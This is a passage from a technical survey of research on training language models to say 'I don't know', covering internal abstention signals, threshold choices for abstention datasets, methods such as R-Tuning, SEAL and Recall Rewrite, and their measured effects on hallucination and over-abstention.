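where $z_{c^*}$ is the highest logit of any token that begins an answer and $z_{a^*}$ is the highest of any token that begins an abstention. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

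In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, typically only about 5% of the attention heads and feed-forward layers had most influence on this margin. The parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the models would still have answered 27% of the questions that had no answer.

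The models contained information about when to abstain that they did not use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to use the outputs of these parts to decide whether to abstain. It was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins. Abstention on answerable questions fell from 32% to 13%.

This order of events is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which abstaining is the default and recognition overrides it. The discrepancy may come from differences in the models' training or in the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages with the key information missing. Such questions often contain only familiar names, so a signal for unfamiliar names would help little.

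A model may still use some of the same internal mechanisms when it abstains for different reasons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. Steering the model's activations along the direction associated with one of these also changed how often it declined the others. Training a model to say "I don't know" might therefore make it refuse more harmless requests, or the reverse. But the experiment steered the model rather than training it, so Che and Li's caution applies here too.

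### Errors that resemble recall

Even a reliable internal signal may not show whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something, rather than whether the result is correct. In their example, a model's strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago helps it to say correctly that he studied there, but can also lead it to claim falsely that he was born there.

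To separate these errors from ordinary guesses, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the answer depended on what the model associated with the name. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. On about 12,300 prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

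Classifiers using the model's internal states distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with scores of 0.91 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For associated errors, the scores were only 0.58 to 0.69. Part of this gap arises because the researchers sorted the errors by the model's internal behaviour, so the effect of abstention training is a more independent test.

Cheang and colleagues trained the model to abstain on 1,000 questions where it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of those where it had made unassociated errors, 28% of those where it had made associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The last two rates are almost the same, so the training did not usefully help the model tell associated errors from correct answers.

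When trained on associated errors instead, the model did little better, abstaining on only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. This suggests that a shortage of suitable examples was not the main problem. Associated errors share no internal pattern that would let the model generalize to new ones.

Abstention training should therefore work best on people, places and works that the model barely recognises, and worst on false details about familiar ones. Users ask most about the familiar ones. For roughly the most popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 52% of the model's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If the abstention rates above apply equally to these subjects, the answers to every 100 questions would change as follows.

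| Type of answer | Before abstention training | Still given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 37 |
| Associated error | 14 | 10 |
| Unassociated error | 34 | 6 |

Wrong answers would fall from 48 to about 16, but the share that are associated errors would rise from under a third to over 60%. The remaining wrong answers would more often concern subjects the model otherwise knows well.

Some associated errors may not be fabrications in the strict sense. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace on one attempt may give Honolulu on another, and it would be a mistake to teach it to answer "I don't know" about such facts. Other associated errors are false answers that a model gives consistently. The base model that always gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as 27% was probably reproducing a real figure that answers a different question. An abstention example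 about that figure might fix that one answer, but these results suggest it would do little for similar errors elsewhere. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against outside sources.

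## Building abstention examples

Whether "I don't know" is the right target depends on the model, so developers usually build abstention examples from the model's own answers. Most methods follow five steps:

1. Ask the model a set of factual questions, once or several times each.
2. Grade its answers, usually by comparing them with reference answers.
3. Choose a threshold, which is the share of answers that must be right for a question to count as known.
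4. Write the targets, with answers for known questions and abstentions for unknown ones.
5. Mix the two kinds of example, add ordinary demonstrations if the model is to be a general assistant, and fine-tune.

The choices at each step can greatly change the resulting model. Two teams used the same trivia questions and sampled ten answers to each, but set their thresholds at opposite ends of the scale.

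### Five questions and two thresholds

Suppose a developer asks a model five questions, ten times each. The table shows each question's target at a threshold of 10%, where one right answer is enough, and at a threshold of 100%, where all ten must be right.

| Question | Right answers out of 10 | Target at 10% | Target at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | Paris | Paris |
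| Which river flows through Turin? | 8 | The Po | I don't know |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 4 | Punta Gorda | I don't know |
| What sport does Maja Jager compete in? | 1 | Archery | I don't know |
| On what date was Maja Jager born? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know |

If the model followed the 10% column on five similar questions, it would attempt four and on average get 2.3 right and 1.7 wrong. If it followed the 100% column, it would attempt one and get it right, which is 1.3 fewer right answers on average.

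The better threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and an abstention is worth nothing, then answering a question that the model gets right with probability $p$ is worthwhile when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A 50% threshold is appropriate when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and a 10% threshold when the harm is only a ninth of the good. A 100% threshold would make sense only if no number of right answers could make up for one wrong answer.

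Ten samples also give a rough estimate of $p$. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten samples right, so the strict threshold will usually label the question unknown. If it gets a question right 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one sample right, and one is enough for the lenient threshold to label the question known.

### Results with the strict threshold

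In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the 100% threshold to build an Idk ("I don't know") dataset for Llama 2 7B Chat. They took the questions from TriviaQA and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. For known questions, the target was one of the model's own right answers, so the data introduced no new facts. For unknown questions, the target was a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

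By this standard, the original model knew 45% of the test questions. After SFT, the model answered 28.6% of all the questions correctly and only 6.0% incorrectly. It correctly abstained on 46.2%, but it also abstained on another 19.2% that the original model knew. That is 43% of the questions that the original model had got right ten times out of ten.

Preference training recovered many of these answers. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half of the data, then sampled its answers to the other half to build preference pairs. For known questions, they marked a right answer as preferred and the abstention as rejected. For unknown questions, they marked the abstention as preferred and a wrong answer as rejected. After DPO on these pairs, right answers rose to 39.3% of all questions, while correct abstentions fell to 38.6%.

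Their main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or correctly abstains on. It was 66.9% when they only prompted the original model to admit ignorance, 74.8% after SFT and 77.9% after DPO. The best method, which sampled ten answers and used a reward model to choose one, reached 79.0%. A model that abstained on every question would score 55.0%.

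The trained models compare less well with constant abstention on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches kept out of training. The original model could answer only 24.6% of these questions, so abstaining on all of them would give a truthful rate of 75.4%. The trained models all scored lower, from 65.2% to 72.3%. They abstained on the right questions to some extent, but the truthful rate favors constant abstention when the questions are this hard.

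Raising the threshold from 10% to 100% made the model abstain more and increased its truthful rate. Part of the increase may come from how the rate is measured, because more test questions are also labeled unknown under a stricter threshold, so more abstentions count as correct.

A developer can train one model to work at several thresholds. Cheng and colleagues combined the datasets for all ten thresholds and began each prompt with a number that indicated how willing the model should be to answer. Users could then make the model more or less cautious by changing the number. At each setting, this model had a higher truthful rate than one trained for that threshold alone.

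### One answer per question

Grading a single answer takes a tenth of the computation. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) posed each question once to three base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. If the answer matched the reference, they put the question in a "certain" set, and otherwise in an "uncertain" one.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this method on multiple-choice questions. LLaMA 7B got 26.8% of one group of MMLU questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so most of the correct answers that put questions in its "certain" set were probably luck. After training to abstain on the others, the model attempted only 9.6% of the test questions and still got more than half of those wrong.

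The single answer can also understate what a model will know after fine-tuning. ParaRel is a set of short questions about facts such as a person's citizenship or native language. LLaMA 7B got 37.8% of them right before fine-tuning and 63.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers. The table shows, per 100 test questions, the effect of replacing the answers to "uncertain" questions with abstentions.

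| Test questions | Targets for "uncertain" questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas as training | True answers | 63.7 | 36.3 | 0 |
| Same subject areas as training | Abstentions | 37.9 | 6.2 | 55.9 |
| New subject areas | True answers | 43.4 | 56.6 | 0 |
| New subject areas | Abstentions | 19.5 | 8.6 | 71.9 |

In the familiar subject areas, the model avoided 30 wrong answers but lost 26 right ones. Gekhman and colleagues got a much better result with SliCK labels, avoiding about five wrong answers for each right one lost. The difference is probably because ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to answer many questions it had failed at first. Some of this improvement may be educated guessing, such as inferring a native language from a surname, but some must come from learning the format. Testing a base model with worked examples in the prompt, as SliCK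 does, should reduce this problem.

### Adding "I am unsure" to the answer

In the main version of Zhang and colleagues' method, every example keeps its true answer, followed by a prompt asking whether the model is sure. The target ends with "I am sure" for questions the model is certain about and "I am unsure" for the rest. This uses all the reference answers, and when the model is unsure, a user sees both its best guess and a warning. Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer only in a side experiment.

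It also has two drawbacks. Training still pushes the model to produce facts it doesn't know, which risks forgetting and guessing. In the training data, "I am unsure" also always follows a correct answer, whereas in use it follows whatever the model has said. The model therefore learns to recognize difficult questions, which is less useful than recognizing wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated this version with average precision. They ranked a model's answers by confidence, calculated the share of answers that were right from the top of the ranking down to each right answer, and averaged those shares. A score of 100% means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Each cell gives the score with the added suffix, then the score after ordinary fine-tuning.

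| Test questions | OpenLLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subject areas | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, same subject areas | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, new subject areas | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

The suffix helped in ten of the twelve comparisons, but most of the gains were small, and LLaMA 7B lost 3.5 points on new ParaRel subjects. All the large gains were for the 13B model. On ParaRel, at least, this was partly because ordinary fine-tuning had worked poorly for the 13B model, leaving it 14 points behind the 7B model on new subjects.

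### Stating confidence in the target

A binary choice between answering and abstaining treats a question the model always gets right the same as one it gets right one time in ten. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) tried to preserve this difference in *Alignment for Honesty*. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama 2 13B Chat and used the 10% threshold.

One question asked for the name of the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model correctly named Gimli in three of its ten answers. In others it was wrong, for instance giving Thorin Oakenshield, who is from *The Hobbit*. The researchers compared four ways of turning these results into training data:

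- The plain version uses the answer "Gimli", because at least one sample was right.
- The numerical version adds the model's success rate, so it would say that the model is about 30% confident.
- The verbal version begins with a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this".
- The multisample version includes the question ten times, with "Gimli" as the target three times and an abstention seven times.

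The table gives results on other TriviaQA questions. "Known" questions are those the original model got right, and "unknown" questions are those that neither the original nor the fine-tuned model got right.

| Method | Abstained on unknown questions | Abstained on known questions | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Plain | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
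| Numerical confidence | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Verbal confidence | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The verbal-confidence model gave almost as many right answers as the original model, which got 73.7% right and never abstained. However, Yang and colleagues also counted a response as right if it expressed ignorance but included the right answer.

The plain and confidence versions contained abstentions for the same questions and differed only in the wording of the known answers, so describing degrees of confidence about known facts seems to have helped the model recognize unknown ones. The effect was larger on 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model was very unlikely to know. It abstained on 34% of them after plain training, 80% after verbal-confidence training and 87% after numerical-confidence training.

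Greedy decoding would be a simpler explanation for why the multisample model abstained most on both known and unknown questions. For the dwarf question, the model that best fits the training data would abstain with 70% probability, so greedy decoding would make it abstain every time. The model should therefore tend to abstain whenever fewer than about half of its samples are right, which makes the effective threshold much stricter than 10%.

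None of these versions made the model noticeably less helpful at other tasks. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 rated the model's responses to requests such as summarizing and creative writing at 8.62 before training, 8.61 with verbal confidence and 8.56 with multisample data. Yang and colleagues left open whether the stated confidence was accurate, so answers labelled 90% may not be right nine times out of ten.

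### Selecting examples without reference answers

Reference answers are expensive for specialist topics and can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a version of R-Tuning that sampled ten answers per question and calculated their entropy. It labelled the higher-entropy half of the questions "unsure" and the rest "sure". This gave higher average precision than grading one answer in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU.

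Splitting the questions in half is arbitrary. If a model knows 90% of the answers, at least 40% of the examples will teach it to doubt something it knows. Tjandra and colleagues instead used their semantic entropy threshold. The target was "I don't know the answer" for questions above the threshold and the model's own low-temperature answer for questions below it.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 2,000 questions at a time from sets such as TriviaQA and the biomedical set BioASQ, and also on a combination of three sets. Their score measures the distance from a model that gets everything right, counting both wrong answers and right answers the model fails to give. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always abstains scores 0.71.

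| How they chose questions for abstention | Full-sentence answers | Short answers | Full-sentence answers, new datasets | Short answers, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| One graded answer | 0.399 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| Plain entropy | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.364 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.473 |

Semantic entropy did best in every column. Plain entropy was nearly as good for short answers but much worse for full sentences, where the same answer can take many forms. However, for full sentences, semantic entropy improved on the original model by only 0.016. It also needed a 70-billion-parameter model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. With a small specialized judge, the score was 0.411, worse than without fine-tuning.

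The procedure still needed some reference answers. Tjandra and colleagues chose among their nine thresholds by grading the trained models' answers to 500 validation questions, which is much easier than grading a whole training set.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes building the training data from the model's internal beliefs instead of the correctness of its answers, to reduce both over-abstention and fabrication.

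### Letting the loss choose the tokens

All these methods label a whole question before training begins. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced selective abstention learning (SEAL), which moves the decision into the loss and applies it to each token during training.

SEAL adds a special rejection token, $r$, to the vocabulary. Ordinary SFT rewards only the target token $y_t$. SEAL moves a share $\alpha_t$ of the reward to the rejection token when the model prefers a different token:

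$$\alpha_t = c\left(1 - \frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{\max_w p_\theta(w)}\right).$$

Here $\max_w p_\theta(w)$ is the probability of the model's favourite token, and $c$ is an upper limit, which the researchers set to 0.5. If the target is already the favourite, $\alpha_t$ is zero. If the target has a probability of 10% and the favourite has 40%, $\alpha_t$ is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.375$. The loss is then

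$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \Big[(1-\alpha_t)\log p_\theta(y_t) + \alpha_t \log p_\theta(r)\Big].$$

An additional term penalizes the model for giving the rejection token any probability when its most probable token is correct. Without this term, accuracy fell in all three models the team tested.

After training, a high probability for the rejection token serves as a warning. In the main experiments, the model never printed the token; the decoding procedure compared several possible answers and penalized those in which it was probable. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 32.3% with ordinary SFT to 39.0%. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 25.0% to 29.8%, still below the base model's 33.1%. At least half of each gain remained with ordinary greedy decoding.

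The same token can also trigger an abstention. When asked who wrote the lyrics to "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Brother", an ordinary fine-tuned model answered that Bob Dylan did. The SEAL model began a similar sentence but produced the rejection token in place of the name. The system then replaced the draft with a message that it wasn't sure. Huang and colleagues report that this version answered more known questions correctly than R-Tuning and abstained on more unknown ones.

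The formula can't distinguish ignorance from a preference for different wording. If the target uses "film" where the model would have generated "movie", some of the reward moves to the rejection token. This seems to have done little harm, since scores on two instruction-following tests stayed the same or rose slightly after training on general demonstrations.

### Questions from the model's own training text

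Trivia sets cover only a small part of what people ask an assistant. For Llama 3, Meta generated questions from the pre-training data itself. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a knowledge probe with six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 grade each answer against the passage.
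5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write an abstention.

The fifth step separates fabrications from vague or cautious responses. A reply of "I'm not sure" counts as wrong because it doesn't give the answer, but the model doesn't need an abstention example to correct it. Requiring consistent errors also excludes questions the model sometimes answers correctly, so it isn't trained to abstain on facts it partly knows.

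The passage supplies the reference answer, so the method needs no human graders and can cover any subject in the pre-training data. But errors in that data can end up in the reference answers. Meta therefore added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where contradictory or false statements are common.

When the model repeats a false belief every time, such as attributing "Dear Prudence" to U2, the probe produces an abstention, whereas semantic entropy would keep the false answer as the target. The abstention is clearly better for that question, but results from Cheang and colleagues suggest it would do little for other false beliefs.

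### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions have no answer, so developers can write abstentions for them without testing the model first. These questions may rest on a false premise, concern something that doesn't exist, or omit necessary information.

Models can learn to decline unanswerable questions without being trained on them. After R-Tuning on ordinary questions, LLaMA 7B abstained on 96.6% of FalseQA, which includes requests such as explaining why mice can catch cats. After ordinary fine-tuning, it abstained on only 18.4%, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. On questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called a "Leogoteo", it abstained on 99.2% after R-Tuning and 20.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

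These tests contain no answerable questions, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. The version of R-Tuning that replaced answers scored 97.7% on FalseQA, but it also abstained on 56% of ordinary ParaRel questions and 90% of MMLU ones. The FalseQA result is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built a training set called HypoTermInstruct from invented terms. They started with 909 terms and kept 676 after checking them against three search engines and a large text corpus. They then wrote questions that combine an invented term with a real one, such as what nanorobots could do in medicine with the help of "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". In the target answer, the model gives information about nanorobots and then says it has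 no information about the other term. The set also includes questions with only real terms.

HypoTermInstruct was tested in 800 fine-tuning runs on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each run with HypoTermInstruct had a matching run with the same settings and number of examples. The only difference was that HypoTermInstruct replaced 13% of the ordinary demonstrations. The table gives the median change in each score.

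| Model | Invented terms | True claims in longer answers | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | +0.19% | +0.39% | −0.26% | −1.87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +1.15% | +0.86% | −0.26% | −0.58% |
| Gemma 3 4B base | +24.95% | +0.69% | −0.35% | −2.29% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | +25.91% | +0.61% | −0.31% | −0.46% |

Gemma learned to recognize invented terms, while Llama barely improved. For both models, the effect on claims about real people and things was less than one percentage point. Invented terms may be too easy to identify. Names like "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" sound made up, whereas an obscure archer's name sounds like any other.

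The drawbacks were also small. Models said slightly more often that they lacked information about real terms, but they ignored those terms less often, so they gave more substantive answers overall. The fall in safety scores was statistically significant only for the base models. The models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, whereas the steering experiments by Itai and colleagues had suggested that abstention training might make models refuse more harmless ones. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the data taught models to be as helpful as possible whenever they were certain, and it contained no refusals of harmful requests to balance this.

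### Wording the abstention

A fixed phrase is the simplest target, and a program can detect it without a second model to interpret the response. After the first few words, the rest of the phrase is predictable and adds almost nothing to the loss, so nearly all the training signal comes from the choice between starting an answer and starting an abstention.

Varying the abstention phrase sounds more natural, but the variants have to mean the same thing. For the version of R-Tuning that replaced answers, Zhang and colleagues used 16 expressions from earlier work on unanswerable questions. Some describe the state of human knowledge, such as "There is no scientific evidence", and are false when only the model lacks the answer. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although he is known to have died in Paris.

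Training examples about invented terms can introduce a similar mistake. A model trained to answer "This doesn't exist" may deny the existence of real but obscure things. "I have no information about this" avoids the problem because it is true of both an invented technology and a real one that the model has never learned about.

Examples that explain why a question can't be answered can help a model learn when to abstain. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a set of about 36,000 maths problems made unanswerable by changes such as deleting a key number. Each came with only the label "I don't know". The researchers warn that training on these labels would teach a model to give that answer every time. They therefore had a stronger model work through each problem and conclude either that information was missing or that the premise was false. This gave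 them 23,056 examples with reasoning. They removed any mention of abstention from the training prompts, so the model had to notice the flaw for itself.

Giving a reason for abstaining can also make it easier for the user to supply a missing detail and ask again. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to follow an abstention with a clarification of what is missing, first by SFT on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. But explaining abstentions well doesn't guarantee better judgement about when to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models can use both retrieved documents and their own memory, compared three models fine-tuned for abstention with the models they came from. All three abstained correctly more often but attempted fewer answerable questions. Abstain-R1 abstained correctly 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of the answerable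 questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that abstention rate and attempted 78.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Abstain-R1, whose training didn't include retrieved documents.

For longer responses, a partial answer usually makes the most sense, such as a biography of Maja Jager with "I don't know" only for her date of birth. HypoTermInstruct uses partial answers throughout, so its training examples never reward the model for rejecting a whole question because of one unfamiliar part. But the developer has to test the model on each claim separately, which takes many more questions than testing one answer.

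### When the base model changes

Labels made for one model are less accurate for another. Cheng and colleagues measured this by training Llama 2 7B Chat on three versions of the Idk dataset. The questions were the same, but the labels came from Llama itself or from one of two other models of the same size. The table shows outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained on unknown questions | Abstained on known questions |
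|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 27.7 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 |

After training on Baichuan's labels, Llama abstained on 81% of the questions it could reliably answer, compared with 43% after training on its own labels. Mismatched knowledge is probably not the only cause, because the Mistral and Baichuan datasets also contained more abstentions, which would make any model abstain more often. A cleaner test would keep the number of abstentions the same and change only which questions had them.

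A new base model often differs in both ways. It usually knows more than its predecessor, so the old data contains too many abstentions and attaches some to the wrong questions. Larger Llama 2 models, for example, had fewer questions labelled unknown. If the new model is smaller, the old data instead trains it to give confident answers to questions it can't answer.

The developer can keep the questions and reference answers and repeat only the testing. For the TriviaQA training questions, this takes about 876,000 short answers at ten per question. Llama 3's probe is also easy to repeat because the model does the grading, and SEAL recalculates its labels in every training run. Examples with invented terms stay valid longest because a new model is no more likely to know the terms, but they can also become wrong. If a company launches a product called Nano-Sync Fusion, the old examples will train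 later models to deny knowing about it.

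## Rewriting demonstrations to stay within what the model knows

A model either knows a one-word answer such as "Archery" or doesn't, so a developer can label the whole example as known or unknown. Longer answers usually mix known and unknown claims. Becker and colleagues split 3,467 demonstrations from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers, into an average of 18.5 claims each. Qwen3-4B-Base couldn't reliably recall 13% of the claims, but about two-thirds of the demonstrations contained at least one of them, so dropping those demonstrations would discard most of the data.

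### Selecting whole demonstrations

A milder approach is to rank demonstrations by how familiar they are to the model and keep the top-ranked ones. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called NOVA. NOVA samples several answers to each prompt from the base model, then measures how much the model's internal representations of those answers vary and what share of the answers mean the same as the target. A demonstration counts as familiar if the variation is low and the share is high. NOVA then averages this familiarity ranking with a quality ranking from a reward model trained on expert preferences.

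The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the Alpaca data with answers from GPT-4. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Training data | Supported claims in biographies | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Best 5% by both | 50.5% | 64.6 |

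Selecting demonstrations by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but made the model much worse at following instructions. This is probably because a detailed answer with 18 claims will rarely mean the same as anything the base model produces, so the filter tends to keep short, simple demonstrations. Familiarity also doesn't explain all of NOVA's gain, since three other selection methods that didn't use it reached about 47% with 5% of the data.

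### A definition of knowledge-aligned data

Editing the answers instead of dropping them avoids this loss of variety. Becker and colleagues define the goal formally. For a prompt $P$ and a target answer $R$, let $\mathcal{C}(R \mid P)$ be the set of atomic claims that the model has to supply from its own knowledge, which excludes anything stated in the prompt. Let $\mathcal{K}(M)$ be everything that the base model $M$ knows. A dataset $\mathcal{D}^*$ is knowledge-aligned if

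$$\mathcal{C}(R^* \mid P) \subseteq \mathcal{K}(M) \quad \text{for every } (P, R^*) \in \mathcal{D}^*.$$

The claims include unstated knowledge that an answer depends on. To write a haiku, for example, a model has to know that the form has three lines.

Under this definition, whether the model knows a claim doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. For example, Qwen didn't know that dark matter makes up 85% of the matter in the universe, although this is true. A false claim would count as known if the model firmly believed it.

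Developers can't directly observe $\mathcal{K}(M)$, what the model knows, so they have to approximate it. They can train the model on its own answers, assuming it mostly states things it knows, or they can test whether it knows each claim in an existing answer.

### Using the base model's own answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that more accurate demonstrations can produce a less accurate model. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. On a separate set of test people, the documents raised the share of supported claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. A model fine-tuned on the document-based biographies scored 35.7%, while one fine-tuned on the biographies written from memory scored 37.9%.

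That gap is small, but preference training produced a much larger one. The score fell to 23.5% after DPO on pairs that ranked document-based biographies above those from the model's memory. It was 41.6% when both biographies in each pair came from the model's memory and the more accurate one was ranked higher.

The FLAME method applies this finding to general demonstrations:

1. A fine-tuned model judges whether each prompt calls for facts.
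2. If it doesn't, as with a request for a story about a pig on the moon, the human answer stays.
3. If it does, the base model sees five similar prompts with human answers and writes ten new answers from memory.
4. The developer fine-tunes the base model on the combined data.

With Llama 2 70B, FLAME's version of SFT raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while true ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. General quality doesn't seem to have suffered, since an automatic judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to those of the ordinary SFT model 51.2% of the time. When the base model wrote all the demonstrations, including those for prompts that didn't call for facts, this figure was 48.1%.

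Some of FLAME's new targets are fabrications because base models also hallucinate. Becker and colleagues tried to correct this with Evidence Rewrite. The base model writes an answer and then a version about twice as long. GPT-4o mini splits the longer version into claims, checks each against five Wikipedia passages and writes a new answer from the supported claims. If too few claims are supported, it writes an abstention instead.

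Checking the base model's claims against Wikipedia removes false claims but not lucky guesses. If the model guesses a birthplace correctly, Wikipedia supports the claim and it stays in the data. Both methods also lose facts from the human answer that the model knew but didn't mention.

### Testing each claim in a given answer

UNIT-cut, as Becker and colleagues describe it, splits the human answer into claims, estimates each claim's probability in context under the base model, and removes those below a threshold. This takes little computation, but the probability also depends on the claim's wording and position in the answer.

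Recall Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues introduced, asks the base model questions instead. It has five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the human answer into claims and marks those that depend on knowledge. Opinions and simple inferences from the prompt stay in any case.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each marked claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
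4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. It removes the unknown claims from the human answer with as few other changes as possible, or writes an abstention if too little is left.

Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail and contradict the claim. The rule is

$$\text{known} \iff \big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \ \text{ and } \ \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2.$$

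At least two questions must have an entailing answer, because one question might give the answer away. At most two may have a contradicting answer, because a vague question can have several correct answers.

One prompt asked for the capital of Poland in 1640. The volunteer answered "Warsaw" and added that it became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. To test this added claim, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions that each asked for both the city and the year. Seven of the ten answers gave Warsaw and 1596. The other three, each to a different question, named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin. All five questions therefore had an answer that entailed the claim, which satisfies the first condition, but three also had one that contradicted it, and the limit is two. The claim therefore counted as unknown, and the rewriter cut the sentence.

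That was probably a mistake, because nine of the ten answers gave the right year and the model had separately shown that it knew Warsaw was the capital in 1640. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed even though only four answers entailed it, because none contradicted it. The questions for that claim had mentioned Kraków, which made answers with the wrong cities less likely.

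Such clear cases are uncommon. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed, 392 (5%) had at least six entailing answers out of ten. Another weakness is strict marking. For 1,575 of the removed claims (19%), no answer contradicted the claim, but too few entailed it. One such claim was that a large language model processes and generates human language. Most of the base model's answers described "language models" without the word "large", and GPT-5 mini judged them unrelated.

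The method kept 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge. It replaced 302 answers with abstentions. Among the rest, the median rewritten answer kept 97% of its original length.

### Results on Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each version of the data and asked each model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The numbers of false claims below are estimated from the number of supported claims and their share of all claims.

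| Training data | Abstentions | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

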